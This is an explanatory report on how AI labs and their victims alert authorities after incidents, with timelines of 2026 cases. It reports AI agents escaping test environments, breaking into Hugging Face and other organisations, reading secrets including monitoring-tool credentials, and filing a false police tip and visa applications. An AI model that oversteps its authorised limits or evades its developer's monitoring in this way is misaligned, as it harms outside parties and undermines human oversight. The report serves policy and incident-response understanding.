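# Alerting government and law enforcement after a security incident at an AI lab

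## AI lab incidents and the agencies that respond to them

AI labs, the companies that train or evaluate the most capable AI models, can suffer or cause a security incident. A thief may copy a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then run the model without the lab. Or an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act on its own, may stray from the task its lab set and enter another company's systems. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

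Whether someone steals from an AI lab or the lab's own agent breaks into another company's systems, the lab must decide whether to tell the authorities, which ones, how soon and how much. A lab that reports a theft is a victim asking for help. If its agent broke into another company, that company is the victim and may not yet know who was in its systems, while the lab holds much of the evidence and may be liable for the damage. Governments designed their arrangements for computer break-ins around thefts like the first case, and they are still working out how to handle break-ins by AI agents.

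### Intrusions and control incidents

An intrusion happens when an outsider, or an insider without permission, gains access to a lab's systems, models or data. Security teams have dealt with intrusions for decades, but break-ins by AI agents had no official US definition until 16 October 2026, when *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this set of ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

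Under that definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge of it. The limits can be implicit. For example, a lab that has an agent attack a mock server in a test doesn't need to list every real server that is off limits. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the lab. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. One example would be an agent that finds a working password for an outside system but whose run ends before it tries the password.

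How an event is classified depends heavily on the word "significant", but the agencies don't set a threshold for it. They advise each lab to draw up its own criteria and severity scores, and they leave further work on scoring for later. Two labs could, in good faith, log the same event differently, one as a control incident and the other as a near-miss.

An agent's action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An attacker can direct an agent by planting text that it reads and treats as an order (prompt injection), or by tampering with a model in advance so that it misbehaves on cue (a backdoor). The agencies count what the agent then does as instructed, and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review read the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The rule makes sense on that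 reading, because an agent following an attacker's orders is a tool, and the police can look for the attacker. If nobody directed the agent, the fault lies somewhere in the training, the task or the controls. An action can still be uninstructed if the lab was careless. One of the agencies' examples of a control incident is an agent that exploits a misconfiguration left by human error.

A hijacked agent and one that misbehaves on its own can look the same from outside. A company that finds someone else's agent in its systems may be unable to tell from its own logs whether anyone sent it, and the lab may need time to find out too. They can easily learn the answer only after they should have first called the authorities.

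The agencies distinguish control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or the information on it. Some control incidents involve no hacking. For example, an AI agent might move machinery without authority, contact outsiders, or make payments that nobody approved. An agency that specialises in defending networks may be of little help in such cases.

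One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. When an agent breaks into another company, the lab has a control incident and the company has a cybersecurity incident, and both may have to report it to the authorities. Both kinds of incident can also happen at the same lab. The agencies tell labs to pay particular attention to channels through which model weights could be copied. If an agent copied its own weights to a machine beyond the lab's reach, the agent would be the source of the incident and the lab's most valuable property would be the target. The older statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote beside their new one, also covers violations of an organisation's security policies as well as threats to its data. Under that definition, an agent that breaks its operator's rules has arguably caused a cybersecurity incident even if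 it never touches anyone else's computer.

NIST still looks likely to keep the division. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating its incident-response guidelines among the next steps. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It has set no deadlines.

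### The American division of labour

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which Barack Obama issued on 26 July 2016, shapes who responds when a lab calls the US government. Lisa Monaco, his homeland security adviser, said the directive would help with a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

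Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), federal agencies do three kinds of work at the same time in any cyber incident.

- Threat response means investigating the incident and stopping whoever or whatever is behind it. Investigators collect evidence at the victim's site, look for related incidents and further victims, and work on attribution, which means establishing who or what was responsible. The Justice Department leads, through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a joint task force.
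- Asset response means helping the victim protect and restore its systems, and finding others who may share the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads. The directive names a centre within the department whose work CISA has since taken over.
- Intelligence support means building a picture of the threat and spotting what the government does not know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

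A government message reprinted by Government Technology compares a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the police. A private company will deal with these two groups, while the intelligence work goes on in the background.

The directive assigns formal lead agencies only for a "significant" incident, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A foreign state's theft of a leading model's weights would very probably qualify. An AI agent's unintended access to one small firm's test server probably would not. The same kinds of response work would still go on, but the directive would put no agency formally in charge. For significant incidents, the agencies can also form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that may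 include companies and foreign counterparts.

Under the directive's principles, whichever agency hears of an incident first must rapidly tell the other relevant agencies, so a lab that calls the wrong one should not lose much. Federal responders also generally defer to the "affected entity" on telling other companies and the public.

Although it suits an intrusion, that deference works badly for a control incident. The directive defines a cyber incident as any event on or through a network that jeopardises a computer system or its data, so a break-in by an AI agent qualifies even without a human attacker. But the directive assumes that the caller is the victim, and it has no provision for a lab that reports harm its own agent caused. If a lab's agent breaks into another company, that company would most naturally count as the affected entity. It would then get the technical help and the say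 over publicity, while the FBI would be interested in the lab as a source of evidence, or conceivably as a suspect.

PPD-41 still appears to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)'s *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) explains that presidential directives have the same legal effect as executive orders and survive a change of president unless a later directive supersedes them. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cites four unnamed people who said the White House planned to re-examine PPD-41 among other policies, and who cautioned that the plans might change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), Donald Trump rescinded two older directives on the security of military and intelligence systems. He did not name PPD-41,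 and the memorandum says it should not be read as implicitly superseding existing directives. As of late November 2026, there is no public sign of a repeal. A secret rule about whom companies should call would be of little use to them, but some doubt remains because, as EPIC notes, presidents need not publish their directives and may classify them.

The current National Cyber Incident Response Plan, the government's framework for coordinating this work, also dates from 2016. CISA published a proposed replacement, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), labelled it pre-decisional, and took comments until 14 February 2025. Matthews still described the update as a draft in a late 2026 Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The draft would keep the main roles the same, with the FBI investigating and countering the threat and CISA helping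 the victims. A lab writing its emergency plan today can reasonably base it on the 2016 division of roles.

### Who the agencies are

Most of these bodies existed before anyone worried about AI agents, and only some of them have powers over a lab.

- The FBI investigates computer crime in the United States and leads threat response.
- CISA defends the federal government's civilian networks, helps victims of cyber incidents and leads asset response.
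- The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, oversees the security of military and intelligence systems and has its own AI security centre, the Super Intelligence Security Center.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is NIST's AI standards and testing centre; it went by the name CAISI until autumn 2026 and has no police or regulatory powers.
- The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force, created in October 2026, that coordinates federal policy on AI.
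- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- National cyber incident teams, which EU law calls computer security incident response teams, take in notifications in each member state and help victims.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical help and leaves criminal investigation to the police and the National Crime Agency.
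- The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, gives technical advice and help.
- The Australian Federal Police investigate cybercrime under Australia's federal law.

The American entries are changing. CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce by August 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) that asked Congress's auditors to examine the effects. In late November a White House official told the conservative outlet Townhall that CISA was dropping its hiring limits. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) describes a plan to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff, followed by 400 or more. These are still plans, and new recruits take time to train, so for now a lab that asks CISA for asset response is relying on a depleted agency.

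The role of the Super Intelligence Force is less clear. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it on 4 October, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the president's announcement gave no indication of what authority or oversight duties the group would have. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the group has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government and is expected to examine how companies now report AI-related breaches and hacks. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

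Clayton may have fewer jobs by then. He also became acting national cyber director in November (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*), and the White House is seeking Senate confirmation of a permanent director. For now, he leads the Force, the White House cyber office and the intelligence side of the PPD-41 arrangement. That gives him considerable influence over future reporting rules, but the Force is still not the place to call first, because the FBI and CISA have the responders.

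### Alerts, reports and public disclosure

Suppose a lab's engineers discover that someone has been copying files from the server that holds a model's weights. They call the FBI within an hour, before they know many of the facts. That call is an alert, the first message to an agency. The following week, the lab's lawyers send a regulator a report, the fuller written account that a statute requires by a set deadline. When the company publishes a blog post about the incident or warns its investors, it makes a public disclosure.

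The steps need not come in that order, and taking one does not replace another. A blog post gives investigators little information and alerts the thief that the lab has noticed. Calling the FBI does not by itself meet a regulator's deadline, even though PPD-41 requires the agencies to share the news with each other. Warning affected parties, meaning people or organisations outside the lab whose systems or data the incident touched, is also a separate step. The October paper has different practices for affected parties, the government and the public. According to the National Law Review's summary of them, a lab should make its legally required reports before it shares anything voluntarily with CAISSI or the NSA's centre.

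A lab that sends an alert also gives up some control over publicity, but less than its executives may fear. When the lab is the affected entity, federal responders will generally leave it to the lab to tell the public. Under PPD-41, they may make their own statement if they see a significant federal interest in doing so, and they need only coordinate with the lab "to the extent possible".

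## How labs find out, and how long the first alert takes

In several of the AI incidents of 2026, the agents had finished days, weeks or months before anyone at the lab knew what they had done. Where the published dates allow a breakdown, the labs took far longer to discover an incident than to decide whom to alert.

### Four steps from event to alert

An incident usually passes through four steps before an agency hears of it from the lab, and each step can use up time.

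- The event is what the agent or intruder does. It can last for days, especially over a weekend or inside an automated test that nobody is watching.
- Detection comes when somebody notices that something is wrong. Labs run so many tests at once that staff can easily miss one bad run, or take an alarm for normal test behaviour.
- Attribution comes next. After a break-in by an AI agent, the victim has the traces of the attack and the lab has the agent's logs, and they may not know to compare them.
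- The alert comes last. By this point the lab knows enough to call, and any further delay comes from checking facts, taking advice and making a decision.

The order can change, because a company can report a break-in to the police before it knows who did it. A lab that finds an incident in its own logs detects and attributes it at almost the same time, because it knows whose agents were involved. A control incident with an outside victim therefore has two timelines, one for the victim and one for the lab, and they can be a week or more apart.

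### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gave the first detailed chronology, drawing on Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and unnamed people familiar with the investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with its own dates, which match the Reuters account in outline but differ on some details.

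Reuters' sources said the agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, but OpenAI's chronology has agents on the public internet on 8 July. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

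Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days, though exactly when is unclear. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday or perhaps Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

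A language model that sorts security signals flagged the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face estimated that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models it tried had blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

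In its post of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had already reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. Reuters' sources said the company had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the agents. If the FBI was one of the agencies in the post, as seems likely, the call came between 11 and 16 July. Hugging Face therefore alerted the authorities at most five days after the break-in began, without knowing who was responsible. Its post described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model.

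OpenAI read the news and got in touch the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. Wolf and others told Reuters that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. The dates may differ because one account counts the customer enquiry and the other doesn't. OpenAI has not said whether this is one of the inaccuracies it had in mind.

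Over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Reuters, OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs that an agent had escaped its testing constraints. Reuters could not establish what had prompted them to look, but OpenAI's report points to an alert that a monitoring tool raised at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure in a later round of activity. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that Sunday, the company might have taken longer to find out what they had done to Hugging Face.

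Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some for the monitoring tool.

Attribution took about another day and required information from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Four days earlier, Hugging Face had told the public that it didn't know which model was responsible.

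OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, but didn't mention that Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. Other affected parties waited longer to be notified. The agents had had access to one outside account since 9 July. On 28 July, OpenAI was still reviewing such cases and said it would continue to notify the owners of the services.

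OpenAI detected a problem eight days after 11 July, connected it with Hugging Face a day later, and told the victim almost immediately after that. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the affected companies, but no government agency. OpenAI may well have called one, though the public record doesn't show when.

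For at least four days, law enforcement had a report about an unknown attacker while the company that could have identified the attacker had not started looking. The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, which could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. If it had, its agents would have begun without knowing the attacker's identity.

OpenAI is the main source for its own detection dates. It hired CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, but it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the company's investigation process.

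### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before 19 July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline that day, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

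Each time, someone at OpenAI noticed something, and the delay came from working out what it meant. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another. It also acknowledged that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. During a test of how well agents can carry out attacks, an on-call engineer who sees an agent attacking something could reasonably assume that the test is working.

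OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Reuters later paraphrased this as "should have", a stronger admission than the company made. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and to whom.

The volume of testing made the problem worse. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. One source also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether those tests were related to the July agent.

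An earlier episode did not become public until September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and used them to send oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like an attempt to map or test the network, though they saw no sign that it had led to a breach. Two outside experts agreed that the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents.

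OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event. Its August report describes an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond that description. OpenAI said it had privately notified Hugging Face of what Wiedermann-Moeller found. If he is right, Hugging Face learned of the additional probing about four months after the event, and only because an outsider had investigated.

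OpenAI caught something in May, June and early July, but the tests continued. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach. It might have, but a warning to Hugging Face might have done more good. If Hugging Face had known that agents were testing its defences in May, it could have tightened them and watched more closely, whatever OpenAI decided about its own tests.

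### Incidents in old test records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three outside organisations. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, so staff who read a few hundred logs a week would probably never have come across one.

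No alarm went off at Anthropic when these break-ins happened. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that the affected organisations didn't detect them at the time either. According to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three failed to notice, which implies that one did. On either account, at least two organisations didn't know that an outside AI agent was in their systems.

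The dates of the break-ins are less precise than the date of the announcement. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests went back as far as April. In a congressional oversight letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic to say by 24 August when each test began, when the model got into the other companies' systems, when Anthropic learned of it and when it fully stopped the model's activities. The office also raised the possibility that the breaches had gone unnoticed for months. If the earliest breach dates from April, it went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had the evidence in its own records throughout that time but no particular reason to check them until a scandal at a competitor.

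A second batch of cases came out on 9 October. The more precisely dated one began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

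According to dates from the police in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, ended the automated test and told the police on 7 October. They met the next day. The police had received the tip in July, but the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police found it in their records only after Anthropic called.

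Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank. The police could therefore hardly have traced the tip, and only Anthropic could connect it to an AI agent.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, with 72 before detection and nine between detection and the call. A reporting deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident would cover only the last nine days. To shorten the first 72, a rule would have to make labs check what their agents have been doing.

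The tip also shows that a one-off search can miss incidents. It reached the police site 12 days before Anthropic announced the results of its July review, but the company didn't find it for another two months. The review may not have covered this kind of test, which involved ordinary web browsing instead of hacking exercises.

In the same period, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department never processed them. Entrepreneur gives no date for the submissions, so the delay can't be calculated. Anthropic said it had notified each government agency involved in its cases and briefed the White House.

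Google's incident took place in May, and the company publicly confirmed it in September, three to five months later. Those dates don't show when Google found out or whether it had told an agency before the public confirmation.

### The delays side by side

The table lists the first dated message from the lab or victim to anyone outside it. Some of these messages were warnings to victims or public disclosures rather than alerts to an agency. All dates are in 2026, and a dash marks a date missing from the accounts above.

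| Incident | Event | Detection | First dated message | Days from event to message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, victim's timeline | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July | 5 at most |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's timeline | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
| Earlier probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | Outside researcher, September | – | At least 111 to detection |
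| Three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, between 21 and 30 July | Public, 30 July | About 90 to 120 for the earliest |
| Visa applications by Anthropic's agents | – | – | State Department, by 10 October | – |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 81 |
| Google incident | May | – | Public, September | About 90 to 150 |

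The delay was shortest at Hugging Face, which noticed the attack itself. It had staff and tools to watch its production servers, and the attack was large enough for them to detect. If an intrusion is harder to notice, or the victim is a smaller company, the lab may be the only party able to raise the alarm. That seems to have been the case in at least two of Anthropic's three break-ins.

More than once, outsiders have also discovered an OpenAI incident before the company did. Researchers have linked its agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them publicly.

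An agency therefore can't assume that the first call about an AI agent will come from the lab that runs it. The caller may be a victim who describes an unknown hacker, or a researcher with a theory. The agency may then have to work out which lab to call, and that lab may not yet know whether its agent was involved. A lab can shorten this stage by searching its own logs whenever another company reports an attack that looks like the work of an AI agent. OpenAI had such a report on 17 July and asked whether its own data was safe.

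### Incidents nobody has disclosed

These figures can't give a typical delay, because the table includes an incident only once somebody has found it and made it public. If an agent got into a company's systems in September 2026 and the agent's lab took 120 days to notice, the case wouldn't surface until the last days of December at the earliest. A list drawn up in November would miss it but include recent incidents that people found quickly. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than the table suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

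The number of incidents is just as uncertain. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had hacked real-world systems. The timing suggests that publicity led companies to look for incidents, disclose them, or both. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab that reports nothing has well-behaved agents or has never checked its old test runs.

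A lab may also know about an incident and decide not to report it, as OpenAI did after an intrusion in 2023. In such cases, the delay before an alert has no upper limit.

Finally, every incident in the table is a control incident, and none involves an outsider stealing model weights. The delays may therefore be a poor guide to how long an alert would take after that kind of theft. The Philadelphia agent left its tip in a police database, and OpenAI's agents left files on outside services that responders could find. A competent thief would try to leave much less evidence. As the only victim, the lab would also have no second company to compare evidence with.

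## Who decides to alert the authorities

US law often lets a lab keep quiet about an incident it knows of. As of September 2026, no reporting system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they found it, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Companies are legally required to report some incidents, for example because they expose personal data. Otherwise, the company decides whether to alert the authorities, and its decision can depend on which employee hears the news first and whom they think they have to ask.

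### From the on-call engineer to the board

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, says that a developer's technical, legal and security teams lead incident response, with government agencies joining in serious cases. Labs publish little about how those teams divide the authority.

- The responder on call can open an investigation, raise its severity and often stop a test run, but can't normally speak for the company to an agency. An alert stalls here if the responder takes the event for ordinary test behaviour, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.
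- The security chief can order containment and bring in outside investigators, and may already know someone at the FBI. After an intrusion, when the lab is the victim, a chief may feel free to make an informal call. If the lab's own agent has broken into another company, the same call is closer to a confession, and most chiefs would ask the lawyers first.
- The general counsel works out whether a law requires a report and advises on anything beyond that. Counsel may have no formal veto, but few executives would ignore a lawyer who tells them to wait until the facts are complete.
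- The chief executive can overrule everyone below and settle the matter in minutes. The alert stalls if the news arrives late, or if the chief executive decides that the incident is too small.
- The board, or a safety committee drawn from it, can tell the chief executive to call. It relies on management for its information, so it may hear only after management has decided.

In an Australian case, the decision to alert the authorities seems to have stalled inside OpenAI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. The choice of inbox also suggests that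 nobody had decided in advance whom to contact.

### The OpenAI forum breach of 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders held back an alert about a security breach. Early that year, a hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

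OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. They also did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to Fortune (2024). The breach became public on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the incident.

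The executives based their decision on who they thought the hacker was. They believed the person had no government ties, according to the summary of the Times report in Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, and The Independent reports that the company did not consider the breach a threat to national security. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* also cites the breach's limited scope. If the executives were right, their choice is easy to defend. The company had lost no model weights and had no customers to protect, and calling the FBI would have taken up staff time and risked a leak.

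OpenAI was poorly placed to judge the hacker's identity. A victim can see what an intruder did on its own servers, but the FBI can also compare that with other victims' cases and use legal powers to obtain records from internet providers. Even a hacker acting alone can sell stolen designs to a foreign government, and OpenAI could hardly rule that out by itself.

GZERO Media's *Oh btw, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* recounts that some employees saw the breach differently, arguing that if a private individual could get in, so could a foreign adversary such as China. That is a stronger argument for better security than for calling the FBI, which could not have fixed OpenAI's forum. An alert might still have helped the bureau warn other labs about the same hacker.

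After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 and told the Times that the memo was not the reason. The board knew about the breach and had his written warning, but there is no public sign that it revisited the decision about the FBI.

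### How sure a lab needs to be

A simple calculation shows how much doubt a lab can have and still be right to call. Let p be the probability that the incident is real, in the sense that an agency would need to know about it. A timely alert about a real incident saves B. A needless alert costs C, in staff time, legal fees, embarrassment and wasted hours at the agency. On average, an alert is worth pB − (1 − p)C, while silence is worth nothing. The lab should therefore send the alert when

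p > C / (B + C).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a needless alert does 1 unit of harm and a timely one prevents 20. A lab should then alert the authorities if the chance that the alert is needed exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. This threshold drops to about 1% if a timely alert prevents 100 units of harm, and rises to about 17% if it prevents only 5. Nobody has measured these harms for an AI lab, but the threshold is well below 50% whenever a missed incident would do much more damage than a false alarm. At the 5% threshold, an executive who was 90% sure that the forum hacker had no government ties should still have called the FBI.

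The formula can also justify too many alerts. At the 5% threshold, a lab would send 20 needless alerts for every useful one. A single lab might tolerate that, but an agency that hears from many labs would start to give them less attention, especially one as short of staff as CISA. Each alert would then do less good, so the threshold should rise. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns against laws with overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting.

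Even above the threshold, a lab may do better to wait if good evidence is about to arrive. Suppose that one more day with the logs would settle the question for certain, but that the delay would forfeit a fraction d of the benefit. By waiting, the lab avoids a needless alert, which is worth (1 − p)C on average, and loses pdB. Waiting pays only if

d < (1 − p)C / (pB).

With the same illustrative figures and p at 10%, the lab should wait if the delay would lose less than 45% of the benefit. With p at 50%, the limit falls to 5%. A lab can therefore reasonably check its logs first if its suspicion is faint, but it should usually call straight away if the suspicion is strong.

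This version overstates the benefit of waiting, because a day with the logs rarely settles anything for certain. In the Medicare case, the internal investigation took about a month. During such a wait, an intruder can copy more files, old logs can expire, and affected parties may keep using stolen passwords. Waiting does give the lab a more accurate message and a better idea of which agency to call, but the lab can get much of that benefit by calling early, marking what it has not confirmed, and sending corrections later.

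The result also depends on whose losses the lab counts. After a control incident, the lab bears much of the burden of an alert, while the affected party gets much of the benefit. If the lab counts only 2 of the 20 units of loss as its own, its threshold for alerting rises from about 5% to 33%. Fear of lawsuits and regulators raises it further. A lab's executives can therefore reason carefully and still stay silent when an alert would be better for everyone else.

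### What the labs have promised

Each of the big labs publishes a safety framework, a document about how it handles severe risks. These frameworks contain little about who decides to alert the authorities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Staff assess whether an event qualifies, determine its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI then analyses whether the law requires a report or whether any other outreach is "advisable". If a report is due, OpenAI says it will gather information from its investigation and remediation and deliver the report by the deadline. This sequence of steps suits a full report better than a quick alert.

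OpenAI lists seven people or groups who can propose changes to the framework, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer. It doesn't say who decides whether outreach is advisable, although its internal plans may. The framework's definition of "loss of control" includes conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but leaves out breaking into computers. Most of the 2026 break-ins would have to qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that evades its developer's controls.

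xAI (2026) makes a similar promise in its framework of 30 June. When the law makes an incident reportable, xAI "will" give the authorities a copy of its incident report by the deadline. The company assigns "risk owners" to watch for critical incidents, and it "may" cut off user accounts or temporarily shut a system down. Its steps for handling an incident don't include a voluntary call to anyone.

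Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company will "aim to share" relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a "critical capability level" and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A critical capability level is a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. An agent could break into another company without meeting both conditions. The governance section mentions escalation procedures but doesn't name an official, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the section as thin.

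Anthropic has moved away from a firmer promise to alert the government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling* (2024) recommended that Anthropic and other companies specify when they would alert government authorities to risks. Anthropic later promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also committed the company to developing internal procedures for incident scenarios. Neither promise appears in the governance section of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

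This may be partly because Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, as it explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework for California law, covers how it responds to safety incidents, according to Anthropic. The older promise to notify the government was also about a model's capabilities, so it would not have required the company to report a break-in.

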